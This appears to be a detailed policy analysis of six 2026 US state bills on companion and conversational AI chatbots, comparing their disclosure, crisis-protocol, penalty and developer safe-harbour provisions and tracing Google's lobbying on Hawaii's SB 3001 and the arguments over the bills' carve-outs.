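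Colorado's bill adds a third option. An operator could comply by waiting until a child asks before disclosing that the chatbot is artificial. For users of any age who might mistake the chatbot for a person, the bill joins the equivalent conditions with "and", so the operator must give a notice at the start of each day's use, another every three hours and an answer when asked. Adults would then be entitled to more notices than some children, which legislators are unlikely to have intended.

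### Suicide, self-harm and therapy

Every bill requires a protocol for responding to users who mention suicide, including "reasonable efforts" to refer them to a crisis service. Five of the six also cover self-harm, but Idaho's original text mentions only "suicidal ideation", so an operator could argue that the protocol doesn't cover a user who describes cutting without a wish to die.

Oregon's law requires more, including detection, prevention and further help after a referral. Transformer said the bills' rules typically include duties to prevent output that prompts suicidal thoughts and to report crisis referrals to the state. But of the six original texts, only Hawaii's requires prevention, and only Hawaii's and Colorado's require reports. Their reporting clauses resemble the one in California's SB 243, and Colorado's bill uses the same start date as California's, July 2027. Colorado's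 bill also specifies that a law enforcement agency does not count as a crisis service.

Five of the bills forbid operators to "knowingly and intentionally" program a chatbot to indicate explicitly that it is designed to provide professional mental health care. If a chatbot claims to be a licensed therapist but nobody programmed it to, the operator has probably not broken this rule. Colorado's broader version covers anything in the chatbot's advertising, interface or output that implies its answers are equivalent to a licensed health professional's, and it applies the same rule to legal, accounting and financial advice. Oregon's law has no specific rule on therapy, but it bars AI companions from misrepresenting their capabilities to minors.

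### Penalties and lawsuits

Most of the bills cap the penalties an operator can owe. Suppose a court finds 10,000 violations and sets the penalty at $1,000 for each. Under Colorado's bill, which has no cap, the operator would owe $10 million. Hawaii's bill would cap the total at $1 million. The bills in Arizona, Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska would cap it at $500,000, so violations after the 500th would add nothing to the penalty.

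Actual damages can raise the total. Suppose the same violations caused users $3 million in provable losses. Arizona's, Hawaii's and Idaho's bills make the operator liable for the damages or the capped penalty, whichever is greater, so it would owe $3 million. The Nebraska Legislature's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) lets the attorney general seek both, for a total of $3.5 million. Georgia's and Colorado's bills specify only penalties, so their totals stay at $500,000 and $10 million.

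The Arizona and Idaho bills leave it unclear who could claim those damages. Both bar private suits and authorise the attorney general to seek civil penalties, but neither expressly authorises anyone to sue for actual damages. Nebraska's bill avoids this problem by letting the attorney general sue "on behalf of any person aggrieved".

The caps apply "per operator", and the bills don't specify whether they reset with each lawsuit or each year. If the bills are read literally, an operator that had already paid $500,000 could break the law again without further penalty, though a court could still order it to stop.

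None of the six bills gives injured users a right to sue. Arizona's, Hawaii's and Idaho's also prevent anyone from using a violation "to support a private right of action under any other law". Under those three bills, parents could still sue an operator for negligence, but they could not base the claim on its failure to adopt the required crisis protocol. Nebraska's bill doesn't include this restriction.

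The restriction matters most in Hawaii, where the bill also makes every violation an unfair or deceptive act or practice. Existing law can let consumers sue over such practices, but the bill's ban on supporting other private suits seems designed to prevent that. Colorado's bill likewise makes a violation a deceptive trade practice. It has no clause on private suits, but its summary names only the attorney general as an enforcer. Georgia's bill authorises the attorney general to sue and mentions no one else.

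### Protection for companies that build models

All six bills contain a developer safe harbour, which Oregon's law lacks. This clause protects a model's maker when another company breaks the law with a chatbot built on that model. For example, if a start-up builds a companion app on OpenAI's model and has no crisis protocol, the start-up is liable, not OpenAI. OpenAI would still be responsible for ChatGPT, which it offers to the public itself.

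In most cases the clause changes little, because the bills' duties apply only to operators, and a company that only supplies a model is usually not one. The clause may matter more in Hawaii, where a company that develops a service can be an operator even if it doesn't offer the service to the public. The clauses state only that the bills do not "create" liability for the developer, so they don't prevent a family from suing a model's maker for negligence or under product-liability law.

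The wording varies in ways that could matter in court. Georgia's clause protects the developer of a whole chatbot, not just of the underlying model, if a separate operator offers the chatbot to the public. Nebraska's covers a system that a third party develops to provide a service "for such developer". Read literally, it would protect a model company that hired a contractor to build its chatbot, but not one whose model an independent start-up used. Colorado's clause protects a person who develops an AI system "if an operator develops" that same system, which is close to circular. These look like errors in adapting a clause that is clearer in Arizona's and Idaho's bills.

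### Whether Oregon's bill was the model

Transformer described the six bills as strikingly similar to Oregon's law "but with new carve-outs", which implies that Oregon's text came first. But three of the bills appear to predate it. Arizona's had its first reading on January 15, according to the Center for Arizona Policy's *HB2311* (2026), and Nebraska's and Hawaii's followed on January 21 and 23. PolicyRisk dates Oregon's original text to January 28 and its first reading to February 2. HMP Global's *Oregon lawmakers propose to regulate AI chatbots to protect kids' mental health* (2026) described Oregon's plans on January 26, but that was still after the other three bills had appeared.

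The other three bills came later. Idaho's was introduced on February 13, according to the Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill 1297* (2026). Colorado's followed on February 19, according to BillTrack50's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), and Georgia's sponsors filed theirs the same day. Their drafters could have read Oregon's bill, but all three bills used the definition and exemptions already in Arizona's.

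The original text of Oregon's bill would have been a poor model for the other bills, even if Oregon's legislators had shared a draft privately before January. It defines its subject differently and lacks the list of human-seeming statements that most closely connects Oregon's final law to the six bills. Senators added that list in February, about four weeks after Arizona's first reading.

Oregon's senators probably took their list from one of the other bills or from a text those bills drew on. Arizona's January text covers statements that "simulate romantic or sexual innuendos", an odd phrase, since a chatbot would make an innuendo rather than simulate one. All six bills contain some version of the phrase. Oregon's final text has the same four items in the same order, but refers to statements that "simulate romantic interest or are sexual innuendo". An editor is more likely to have corrected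 the awkward phrase than to have introduced it.

Much of the remaining similarity could come from California's SB 243, which already had three-hour reminders, limits on sexual content for minors, crisis referrals and damages of $1,000 per violation. The background section of *HB 2311*, a March staff summary from the Arizona House of Representatives, cites California's law and does not mention Oregon.

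Oregon Senator Reynolds contacted TechNet, a trade group whose network includes Google, OpenAI and Meta, according to Jefferson Public Radio (2026). TechNet largely supported the bill but was concerned that it might require more frequent notices than other states' laws. Legislators later changed the reminder from hourly to every three hours. This doesn't show that TechNet supplied any of the bill's wording.

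The six bills almost certainly share a source. They list the same six exemptions in the same order and in nearly the same words, which independent drafters would be very unlikely to do even if they all decided to exempt business software. The shared text must have existed by mid-January, when Arizona's bill appeared.

It also spread beyond the six states. A South Dakota bill to regulate minors' use of chatbots originally included age verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. On February 12, a Senate committee replaced the entire bill with the South Dakota Legislature's *168B*, which has the six exemptions, a $500,000 cap and no age verification. The committee shelved the bill the same day, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 168* (2026).

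Iowa's legislators made a similar switch. Gluck and Fryc listed an early Iowa bill, SSB 3011, among those that define chatbots by their ability to produce unscripted answers to open-ended questions. Its successor, the Iowa General Assembly's *Senate File 2417*, regulates a "conversational AI service" and has the same exemptions, cap and developer safe harbour as Arizona's bill. BillTrack50 (2026) dates it to February 19. Its start date, July 1, 2027, is the same as in Idaho's and Nebraska's bills. In June, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa used much of the Iowa bill's wording in a federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Conversational AI Services Act* (2026).

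The shared wording need not have come from a company or trade group. Arizona's bill was public from mid-January, and legislators elsewhere could have copied it, as they had copied New York's and California's laws. But Nebraska's bill appeared only six days later, and Hawaii's two days after that, so it is more likely that a draft was already circulating. Koustubh Bagchi of the trade group Chamber of Progress told Transformer that he had not seen a model bill. The bills name their legislative sponsors but not the people who wrote the shared wording.

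## What Google asked lawmakers for, February to March 2026

Hawaii has the fullest public record of Google's part in the six bills. Google submitted written testimony for four hearings on SB 3001 between February 10 and March 24, and its representative answered questions at one of them. Each time, the company supported the bill but asked for changes.

### Google's first letter

Nahelani Parsons, representing Google's government affairs team, wrote to two Senate committees for a joint hearing on February 10. The letter is in the same legislative file as Tolentino's *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026), which gives the views of the state's Office of Consumer Protection. Google called the bill "thoughtful and effective" and said a good law could set a minimum standard for the whole industry. It praised the bill's disclosure rules, its parental tools, its ban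 on unpredictable rewards, and its limits on sexual content and on romantic or sentient personas for minors. Google wrote that its chatbot, Gemini, already had safeguards on personas, self-harm and explicit content, so by its account parts of the bill would have required only what it already did.

The letter ended with eight proposed edits. The table compares them with S.D. 1, the Senate's first amended version, which the committees sent forward on February 19.

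| Google's request | Google's reason | What S.D. 1 did |
|---|---|---|
| Remind minors every three hours instead of hourly | Consistency with California and New York, to avoid an "unworkable patchwork" | Made the change |
| Delete the duty to keep a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content | It duplicates the crisis-referral protocol and is not technically feasible | Made the change |
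| Delete notices that the service may not suit minors and that the operator has a duty of care | The clauses are unclear | Made the change |
| Amend the clause on account tools for minors and parents | Parents need a range of privacy settings | Rewrote the clause and dropped its age threshold of 16 |
| Delete the clause making violations an unfair or deceptive act or practice | It amounts to a private right of action | Kept and strengthened the clause |
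| Stop covering guests | Operators can meet the requirements only for logged-in users | Made the change |
| Stop covering systems integrated into other products | The bill would not suit tools such as the AI in Google Maps and Google Docs | Made the change |
| Delay the law for a year after enactment | Companies need time to prepare | Set July 1, 2027 as the start date for the main duties |

Google probably prompted most of these changes. No other witness in the file asked for them, and the committees' explanation overlaps with Google's. Their report, Hawaii Legislature (2026), calls the deleted duty to prevent self-harm content "duplicative", the word Google had used. It also gives parity with other states as a reason for the amendments, though it doesn't credit any change to a particular witness. At least one change was controversial, since the state's health planning agency had praised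 the hourly reminders as a way to reduce addiction-like behaviour.

The comparison with other states supports the three-hour interval, which both California and New York use. It doesn't support deleting the duty to prevent self-harm content, because California's SB 243 has a similar duty. The duty before it required a chatbot to refer users who mention suicide to a crisis service, while this one required the operator to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The second duty wasn't redundant, because a chatbot could give a hotline number and still encourage the user to self-harm.

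Google's claim that the second duty was infeasible is hard to assess. Google wrote that its products give no response when they detect a prohibited prompt or output. It may have meant that a product that gives no response cannot display the crisis notice the clause required. But in the same letter, Google wrote that it immediately refers users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. S.D. 1 still required operators to report each year on their protocols for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal ideation, although it no longer expressly required them to have such protocols.

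Google's reason for excluding guests applies to account settings, but a chatbot can show a break reminder or a crisis line to anyone. The edit also affected more than the protections for minors. The bill gave "account holder" and "user" a single definition, which S.D. 1, the Hawaii Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), limited to people with an account or profile. The crisis protocol covers "user prompts" about suicide, so an operator could argue that it owed no crisis referral to a guest of any age.

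Google gave two examples of integrated systems that it thought the bill should not cover: Google Maps, which uses generative AI to help people discover places, and Gemini in Google Docs, which can summarise a long document. Neither resembles a companion, but the words that Google wanted to delete also covered chatbots inside social media platforms. Those words contradicted the exemption for embedded chatbots already in the original bill, the Hawaii Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

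The Senate clearly rejected only one of Google's requests, which was to delete the unfair-practice clause. Google objected that the clause would let consumers sue, even though the bill separately ruled out private suits. Tolentino had asked for the opposite change, a reference to the state's consumer-protection statute that would give the Office of Consumer Protection clear authority to enforce the law alongside the attorney general. The committees added the reference. Google did not repeat its objection in its next letter.

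S.D. 1 also removed a major protection for minors that Google had not asked to delete, the rule against human-seeming statements such as romantic innuendo and claims to be sentient. The attorney general's office warned that this rule was vague and might violate the First Amendment, and recommended deleting it. The committees replaced it with the office's narrower rule, which applied only when a user was seeking or receiving help in a crisis. Google had cited limits on romantic and sentient personas as a reason for supporting the bill, and it cited them again in its letters of March 4 and March 24, after the Senate had deleted them.

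### Advertising, developers and private lawsuits

S.D. 1 added limits on how operators could use minors' data, after the Office of Consumer Protection asked for such a rule. One provision barred operators from using a minor's personal data for targeted advertising. Google proposed a definition of "targeted advertising" in its second letter, for a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on March 4. The letter is in the same file as the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Written Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026).

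Google's definition covered advertisements based on a person's activity across "nonaffiliated websites or online applications". It excluded those based on activity on the operator's own websites and apps, or on the user's current session. Google owns YouTube, so it could have used what a 15-year-old watched there to choose an advertisement in Gemini, unless one of the bill's other data limits prevented it.

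The letter also proposed new wording for the developer safe harbour. The Judiciary Committee adopted neither proposal. Instead, it extended the data limits to users of all ages, as the Office of Consumer Protection had requested, according to the Hawaii Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 3078* (2026). The resulting text, S.D. 2, also titled *A Bill for an Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (Hawaii Legislature, 2026), kept the earlier changes Google had sought.

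Parsons raised both subjects again at a House committee hearing on March 18, according to Civil Beat's transcript, *House Standing Committee on Economic Development & Technology* (2026). Parsons told legislators that Google's amendments would return the bill to its original purpose and align it with laws in California, Oregon and Washington. The committee's vice chair, Ikaika Hussey, questioned the definition of targeted advertising because it excluded what Hussey understood the term to mean. Parsons could not explain the exclusions and said Google would prefer to remove the advertising rule, which was not in the original bill.

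Parsons said the amendment to the developer safe harbour came from another stakeholder, whom Parsons did not name, and agreed that it only added the word "conversational". But Hussey had just read out another new phrase, "made available to the public", which was also in Google's March 4 letter. That phrase might make the protection depend on who offers a chatbot instead of who developed it.

Hussey then asked whether Google or the technology industry would object to letting injured people sue, as other states do. Parsons promised to check and said the idea might "bring in some challenges". California, Oregon and Washington all allow such suits, so Google wanted alignment with those states on some provisions but not this one. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, who had worked on all three laws, told the committee that technology companies had been neutral on private suits in each state.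 If so, Google's February objection in Hawaii was stronger than the industry's position in those states.

The House committee's version, H.D. 1 (Hawaii Legislature, *A Bill for an Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), removed the data limits and left the developer safe harbour unchanged. Google got the result it preferred on advertising, but the Office of Consumer Protection had also asked the House to remove the limits, two weeks after asking senators to extend them to everyone. Tolentino explained that after "further discussions with stakeholders" the office thought the subject belonged in a comprehensive privacy law, but did not identify the stakeholders. The committee's chair, Greggor Ilagan, presented the change as the office's recommendation.

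In its letter for the next House hearing, on March 24, Google asked for only one change. It wanted to replace the clause on tools for managing a minor's "privacy and account settings" with one on "screen time and account settings". The new clause would have given parents the tools without the existing qualification "as appropriate based on relevant risks", but it would not have mentioned privacy. In February, Google had argued that the law should require a range of privacy settings. The March letter is in the same file as a statement from the state's schools superintendent, Hayashi (2026).

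### Google's position in the other five states

Transformer reported that Google also supported the bills in Nebraska and Arizona. It described no amendments that Google sought in either state, so Google may have done no more than support the bills there. The article does not mention a Google position on the bills in Colorado, Georgia or Idaho, though its phrase "at least three" leaves open whether Google was active there too.

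The House committee's report on the March 18 hearing, Hawaii Legislature (2026), lists the trade groups that testified but not Google, even though Parsons spoke and answered several questions. Google had submitted its written testimony late. The absence of Google from a similar report in another state would therefore be weak evidence that the company wasn't involved.

### Trade groups oppose the Hawaii bill

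Several trade groups were more critical of Hawaii's bill than Google was. In *Hawaii SB 3001 Testimony in Opposition*, Bos (2026), writing for NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, approved of rules on disclosure, explicit content and crisis response but argued that the bill went well beyond them. At the March 18 hearing, Bos objected mainly to the data limits.

In its full written testimony, in the same file as another statement from Hayashi (2026), NetChoice also criticised the bill's definitions. It argued that the bill might cover tutoring tools and customer-service bots, and that the exemption for chatbots limited to "a narrow and discrete topic" offered no workable standard. It warned that annual reports on safety systems could help people evade those systems. NetChoice added that its views did not necessarily represent those of its members, so its opposition cannot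 be attributed to any one company.

TechNet, whose network includes Google, expressed concerns about the bill but did not formally oppose it. In its letter for the March 18 hearing, TechNet argued that the data limits had taken the bill beyond its original focus on transparency and safety. It repeated this complaint in a letter dated March 22, after the House committee had removed the limits.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) opposed the bill in a letter of April 1. By then a second House committee had made the bill stricter than the version Google had supported on March 24. The new version, H.D. 2, required operators to take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques intended to make minors emotionally dependent (Hawaii Department of the Attorney General, *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General*, 2026).

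The disagreement shows that Google was not speaking for the whole industry, but the two sides were closer than "support" and "oppose" suggest. Google, NetChoice and TechNet all wanted to remove the data limits. NetChoice also accepted the basic idea of a law on disclosure and crisis response, which was most of what Google praised. Supporting the bill may have helped Google win changes, since it could present its edits as improvements to a bill it wanted to pass.

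### Whether Google wrote or coordinated the bills

Transformer inferred from the bills' common structure and similar carve-outs that they were "coordinated in some form". Google and the bills' sponsors did not respond to its questions about the carve-outs or Google's role. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said technology lobbyists "supply full bill text and amendments" and use proxy groups to create an appearance of local support, and that they were doing so with these bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google, said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" as it worked with lawmakers provision by provision.

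Supporting a bill, proposing edits to it, supplying its draft and coordinating similar bills across states are different activities, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Google's letters show that it supported Hawaii's bill and proposed edits to it. Transformer reported that Google supported the Nebraska and Arizona bills, but did not report any proposed edits.

There is no direct evidence that Google supplied a draft. Transformer cites no document or witness showing that it did, and Connolly was describing what lobbyists generally do. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance told a Hawaii House committee on April 1 that "Big Tech lobbyists" had probably written SB 3001. But he cited the repeated wording in other states' bills and linked to Transformer's article, so his testimony doesn't independently support the claim.

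Google probably did not write all of Hawaii's original bill, because it asked legislators to delete so much of it. It could still have helped write the wording that the six bills share. Several of its edits were to provisions that set Hawaii's bill apart. Hawaii's was the only one of the six with hourly reminders or a duty to prevent self-harm content, and four of the other five protected only minors with accounts. Google's edits would have made Hawaii's bill more like Arizona's.

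Google's first letter praised SB 3001 for giving tools to the parents of children under 13, but Hawaii's bill set the age at 16. Most of the other bills used 13, so Google may have adapted a letter about another state's bill or worked from a summary of the shared text. The mistake could also be simpler, since 13 is a common threshold in children's privacy rules. Even if Google was comparing several states' bills by February 10, that would not show that it wrote them, because Arizona's had been public for almost four weeks.

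Outside groups sometimes write parts of bills. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, sent Hawaii's House committee a proposed exemption for customer-service chatbots in a letter dated March 17. Ilagan read out nearly the same wording when the committee voted the next day, and the Hawaii Legislature included it in H.D. 1. This makes Connolly's account of how lobbyists work more plausible, but CTIA made its proposal in public testimony under its own name.

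Whether the evidence shows coordination depends on what the word means. Bagchi's remark suggests that Google made similar requests in more than one state, which is coordination within a single company. Parsons's comment that another stakeholder had suggested the developer amendment shows that at least two organisations shared wording in Hawaii. Neither establishes that companies agreed on a common bill. NetChoice's testimony is some evidence against an industry-wide agreement, because it called an exemption found in all six bills unworkable. A single company could still have circulated the shared text.

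## The argument over the carve-outs, March 2026

Legislators had to decide whether the carve-outs in the shared wording were justified, no matter who wrote it. The most detailed arguments appear in testimony on Hawaii's SB 3001, and some come from Colorado. For several disputed clauses, someone had already proposed wording that would have given both sides much of what they wanted.

### Chatbots inside other products

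The critics' best example was My AI, the chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat. In testimony for a March 24 hearing, Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, wrote that Snapchat pins My AI to the top of teenagers' chat lists, that the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, and that children treat it like a friend. SB 3001 would have exempted My AI because it is a feature of a social media app. A stand-alone app that behaved the same way and posed the same risk to children would have had to comply.

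In testimony for the March 18 hearing, Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition made the broader claim that the exemption would cover Google's Gemini and Meta AI (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026). That is only partly right, because the exemption depends on where someone uses the chatbot. Gemini inside Google Docs would be exempt, but a stand-alone Gemini app would not.

The committee's chair, Greggor Ilagan, read the bill as covering both ChatGPT and Gemini. According to Civil Beat's transcript, Ilagan asked Radji Tolentino of the state's Office of Consumer Protection whether that was right, and Tolentino did not know. The clause needed redrafting if a lawyer from an office that expected to enforce the law could not say whether it covered those two chatbots.

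Companies also worried, reasonably, that a law without exemptions would cover a lot of software that nobody treats as a friend. In late March a House committee deleted all of SB 3001's exemptions. CCIA warned that the new definition could catch customer-service bots, productivity tools, AI tutors and language apps. It also listed wellness apps, a weaker example because people in distress may well turn to them. NetChoice had earlier mentioned legal self-help and accessibility tools.

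Google asked for all the exemptions back. The broadband company Charter Communications asked for only four, covering narrow topics, products for businesses, internal use and customer service. It did not ask for one covering embedded features, so legislators could have protected customer-service bots without exempting My AI. Charter's list is in the same file as testimony from the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General.

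A test based on what a feature does would largely satisfy both sides. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, a proposed change to that state's bill, would exempt an embedded feature only if it is not designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotional dependence and is not part of a social media platform. Place suggestions in Google Maps and summaries in Google Docs would stay exempt, but My AI and the version of Meta AI inside Instagram would not.

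This test still leaves a gap for general-purpose assistants. A company that built one into a web browser would not need a crisis protocol for a 15-year-old who tells the assistant about suicidal thoughts, because the assistant is not a companion and the browser is not social media. The gap matters because ChatGPT, the chatbot Adam Raine's parents sued over, is a general-purpose assistant.

Another clause in Colorado's amended bill exempts voice assistants only if they cannot produce sexually explicit output or "maintain dialogue" about suicide or self-harm. Applying that condition to embedded features could be a remedy. A company could then either follow the crisis protocol or prevent its assistant from discussing suicide or self-harm, though the second choice could leave some users worse off. Aloha Independent Living Hawaii, a disability organisation, warned legislators that safety protocols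 might block support that disabled people in crisis rely on.

### Who should be able to sue

None of the six bills gave injured users a right to sue, so enforcement depended on state lawyers. Jaisimha told Transformer that attorneys general may lack the staff and often have to ask for money. Hawaii's Department of the Attorney General wrote on March 4 that enforcement would require more money and staff. The state's Office of Consumer Protection asked for $450,000 to hire a technologist, an attorney and an investigator.

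Tolentino said at the March 18 hearing that the office's lawyers lacked the expertise to analyse algorithms or write well-targeted subpoenas. Ilagan accepted the need but declined to put the money in the bill. In Colorado, the General Assembly's *Final Fiscal Note* (2026) on the version that became law also lists no appropriation or new staff, and projects only a minimal increase in the state's workload.

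Jaisimha also argued that the prospect of lawsuits changes what companies build. As a product manager at Microsoft and Amazon, Jaisimha had met with lawyers who reviewed new features for possible liability before release. This is one person's account, but an underfunded state agency would struggle to influence companies in the same way.

Business groups have long replied that letting individuals sue encourages excessive or frivolous litigation. Their best evidence is Illinois's biometric privacy act, which lets people sue companies that collect fingerprints or face scans without consent. Companies have paid large settlements under the act, but some of that money presumably compensated people for real violations, so the totals alone do not show that the suits were frivolous.

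Two features of the Illinois law made it unusually expensive for companies. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the state's supreme court ruled that people could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), it ruled that a new claim arose with every scan. Legislators responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method.

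Oregon and Washington already require claimants to show an injury, as Jaisimha pointed out to the committee. The Illinois experience therefore supports careful drafting more than a ban on private suits. A chatbot law could require a real injury and limit fixed damages to one payment per person. Companies would still face some weak claims, because people can disagree about what counts as an injury.

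NetChoice objected even to the penalties the state could seek. In a version of its testimony on its website, it called Hawaii's $1 million cap inflated and argued that the penalties would hurt small firms most (NetChoice, 2026). The cap does favour large companies, because further violations don't increase the penalty once a company reaches it. But that also supports the critics' complaint that a large company could treat the penalty as a cost of doing business.

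### Knowing a user's age

Jaisimha told Transformer that the limits on when a company must protect a child were a "technical loophole". Most of the bills contained two separate limits of this kind. They excluded guests, and they required protections only if the company knew with "reasonable certainty" that the user was a child.

Tobin argued that under this knowledge standard an operator could avoid its duties by never asking users' ages and ignoring signs that they were children. Tobin wanted the duties to apply whenever an operator "should reasonably know" that a user is a minor.

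The Chamber of Progress thought Hawaii's existing wording already went too far. Its vice president, Koustubh Bagchi, told Transformer there was "no way to verify a user is a minor without being privacy invasive". This objection is weak against a standard of reasonable certainty, because an operator that is not certain has no duty to find out. It is stronger against Tobin's wording, because if a court might later decide that an operator should have known a user was a minor, the safest course is to check everyone's age, including adults'.

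The dispute was sharper over HB 1782, a separate Hawaii bill that the Young People's Alliance preferred. *HB1782 HD3* (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026) also used "reasonable certainty", but required age assurance for services that pose a material risk to minors. Age assurance can range from estimating a user's age to inspecting an identity document, and CCIA (2026) objected that the bill did not specify which measures would be enough.

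CCIA also wanted both Hawaii bills to protect only children under 13, in line with federal children's privacy law. It argued that a 16-year-old researching a school project needs a wider range of material than a 7-year-old playing games. That is a fair point about research, but the change would have removed the protections from teenagers the age of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine.

Jaisimha offered a compromise definition of "knows" for the April 1 hearing. An operator would "know" whatever it had already learned or inferred about a user's age, including from the user's messages or for advertising. For example, a company whose advertising system had classed a user as 15 could not deny knowing that she was a minor. The definition also states that operators need not start collecting data they do not otherwise collect, so a company with no information about a user's age would not have to ask for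 a passport.

This would have answered most of the privacy objection, although a company could still protect itself by learning as little as possible. The company would also have to act on inferences that are sometimes wrong, so some adults would face restrictions meant for children. Hawaii's legislators took the privacy concern seriously, and in the findings of their final text they recommended avoiding the mandatory collection of identity documents for age checks.

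### Models that operators did not build

Aidgentic, a small company that helps businesses adopt AI, opposed Hawaii's bill because of how it divided responsibility. The company described itself as a local business, though its letterhead gives a New York address. Its chief operating officer, Coltrane Kubo, wrote to the Senate for the February 10 hearing.

Kubo argued that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google control a model's core safeguards, while firms like Aidgentic only build applications on top of the model. Even the largest developers' safeguards can be circumvented. Kubo wrote that making an operator liable for a harmful answer is like blaming a website's builder for a flaw in the browser. The developer safe harbour strengthens this complaint because it protects the company with the most control over the model.

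Most of SB 3001 did not require operators to guarantee a model's output, which Kubo was right to say they cannot do. An operator can display a notice, add a filter, and show a crisis line when a user mentions suicide without changing the model. The bill's limits on sexual content required only "reasonable measures". The exemptions for business products and narrow topics would also have covered many of the tools a firm like Aidgentic might build.

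A model's developer may not know which users are children or whether an operator has switched off a safety feature, and it cannot put a break reminder into another company's app. It makes sense for operators alone to bear those duties. The argument for exempting the developer is much weaker when the model itself encourages self-harm despite an operator's precautions. The developer is then better placed to fix the problem, and a more precise safe harbour would have excluded such cases.

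### Free speech

The original text of the Hawaii State Legislature's *S.B. No. 3001* (2026) restricted the human-seeming statements a chatbot could make to minors, including any that "simulate emotional dependence". The attorney general's office warned in its comments for the February 10 hearing that a court might strike this rule down for either of two reasons.

The first objection was based on the First Amendment. Courts presume that a law is unconstitutional if it restricts speech because of its content, and the bill restricted particular kinds of statement. The second objection was vagueness. The bill did not define its terms, so companies could not be sure what it prohibited and officials might enforce it arbitrarily. For example, officials might disagree about whether a chatbot telling a lonely teenager "I'm always here for you" was simulated dependence or ordinary politeness.

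The office was less worried about the limits on sexually explicit material, because the bill defined sexually explicit conduct and states have more power to protect minors from such material. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks for it, using a less demanding test than the one it usually applies to content-based laws. But the office wanted a definition of "sexually objectify", and suggested defining it as making sexual comments about a user's body or appearance.

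After the Senate deleted the rule on the office's advice, Tobin objected that a chatbot could call itself a child's boyfriend or girlfriend, or claim that nobody else would ever understand the child. Notices that the chatbot is artificial may not keep the child from becoming attached to it. Hawaii's State Council on Mental Health told legislators that the difference between a chatbot and a person may matter less to young people as they become more distressed.

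By April 1 a House committee had added new limits on manipulative techniques, and the attorney general's office took a more constructive approach by offering definitions. One described emotional dependency as a pattern in which a minor develops "an excessive emotional reliance" on a chatbot. The word "excessive" is still vague, and an operator cannot easily observe a child's reliance.

The office's other suggestion was better. The office recommended dropping a general ban on manipulative techniques and keeping a more specific clause that named artificial rewards, simulated exclusivity and pressure to continue. A company can test its chatbot for those. Tobin instead wanted to cover techniques that would foster dependency even if nobody intended them to, such as excessive friendliness. That might protect more children, but it would make the vagueness problem worse.

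Google asked the committee to delete the new limits altogether. The limits were partly meant to restrict romantic and sentient personas, yet Google's letter again praised the bill for restricting them.

How far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output remains uncertain. In testimony for the March 18 hearing, Kris Coffield of the Imua Alliance, a Hawaii group that opposes sexual exploitation, noted that in May 2025 a federal judge had let Megan Garcia's lawsuit proceed past an early constitutional challenge. The settlement ended the case before a higher court could rule on the question.

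### The People-First Chatbot Bill

Consumer and privacy groups had their own model law, which took a different approach to most of these disputes. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) proposed treating chatbots as products, in the same way as a phone charger that starts a fire. Its authors work for the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Fairplay. More than 70 organisations, including the Young People's Alliance, had endorsed the bill by early February, according to Bloomberg Government.

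| | Most of the six state bills | People-First Chatbot Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded chatbots | Exempt | Covered |
| Private suits | None created | Allowed for violations of the privacy and notice rules |
| Fixed sums | $1,000 per violation, payable to the state and usually capped | $5,000 per privacy violation, or $5,000 in total for notice violations, payable to the user |
| Knowledge of age | Actual knowledge or reasonable certainty | Knows or should know from objective circumstances |
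| Developer safe harbour | Included | None |
| Crisis protocol | Required | Not specifically required |

In an ordinary negligence case, an injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under the model bill, a provider is liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care. The family of a teenager who died by suicide would not have to identify what the provider should have done differently, but they would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the death, which may be the hardest part of such a case.

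The bill also regulates data more strictly than the six bills do. It bars companies from using chats to target advertisements and from training models on minors' conversations, and it requires them to assess the risks to users every month. Because it mostly regulates data, notices and liability, it has no list of forbidden emotional statements. Winters and colleagues wrote that they had drafted it to withstand constitutional challenges, though a company sued over its chatbot's words could still raise a free-speech defence.

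Ben Winters told Bloomberg Government that companies which don't sell people's data or use it for targeted advertising "don't have anything to worry about". The text does not support that assurance, since a company that never sold data would still be liable for injuries. The assurance would not help a firm like Aidgentic either, because a provider is anyone who creates, distributes or makes available a chatbot. Some companies might respond by shutting out minors, the outcome Governor Newsom feared when he vetoed California's LEAD for Kids.

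The model bill's provisions for private suits are also closer to Illinois's than to Oregon's. The bill treats a violation of the privacy or notice rules as an injury in itself, and the $5,000 for privacy violations applies to each one. Business groups' warnings about mass litigation are therefore more persuasive against this bill than against a law like Washington's.

Parts of the model bill may have made it into one of the six bills anyway. Colorado's bill has an unusually broad rule against implying that a chatbot's answers are equivalent to a licensed professional's. The rule closely matches one in the model bill and names the same professions. Winters and colleagues published the model bill in January, about a month before Colorado's bill appeared.

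### Whether a weak law is better than none

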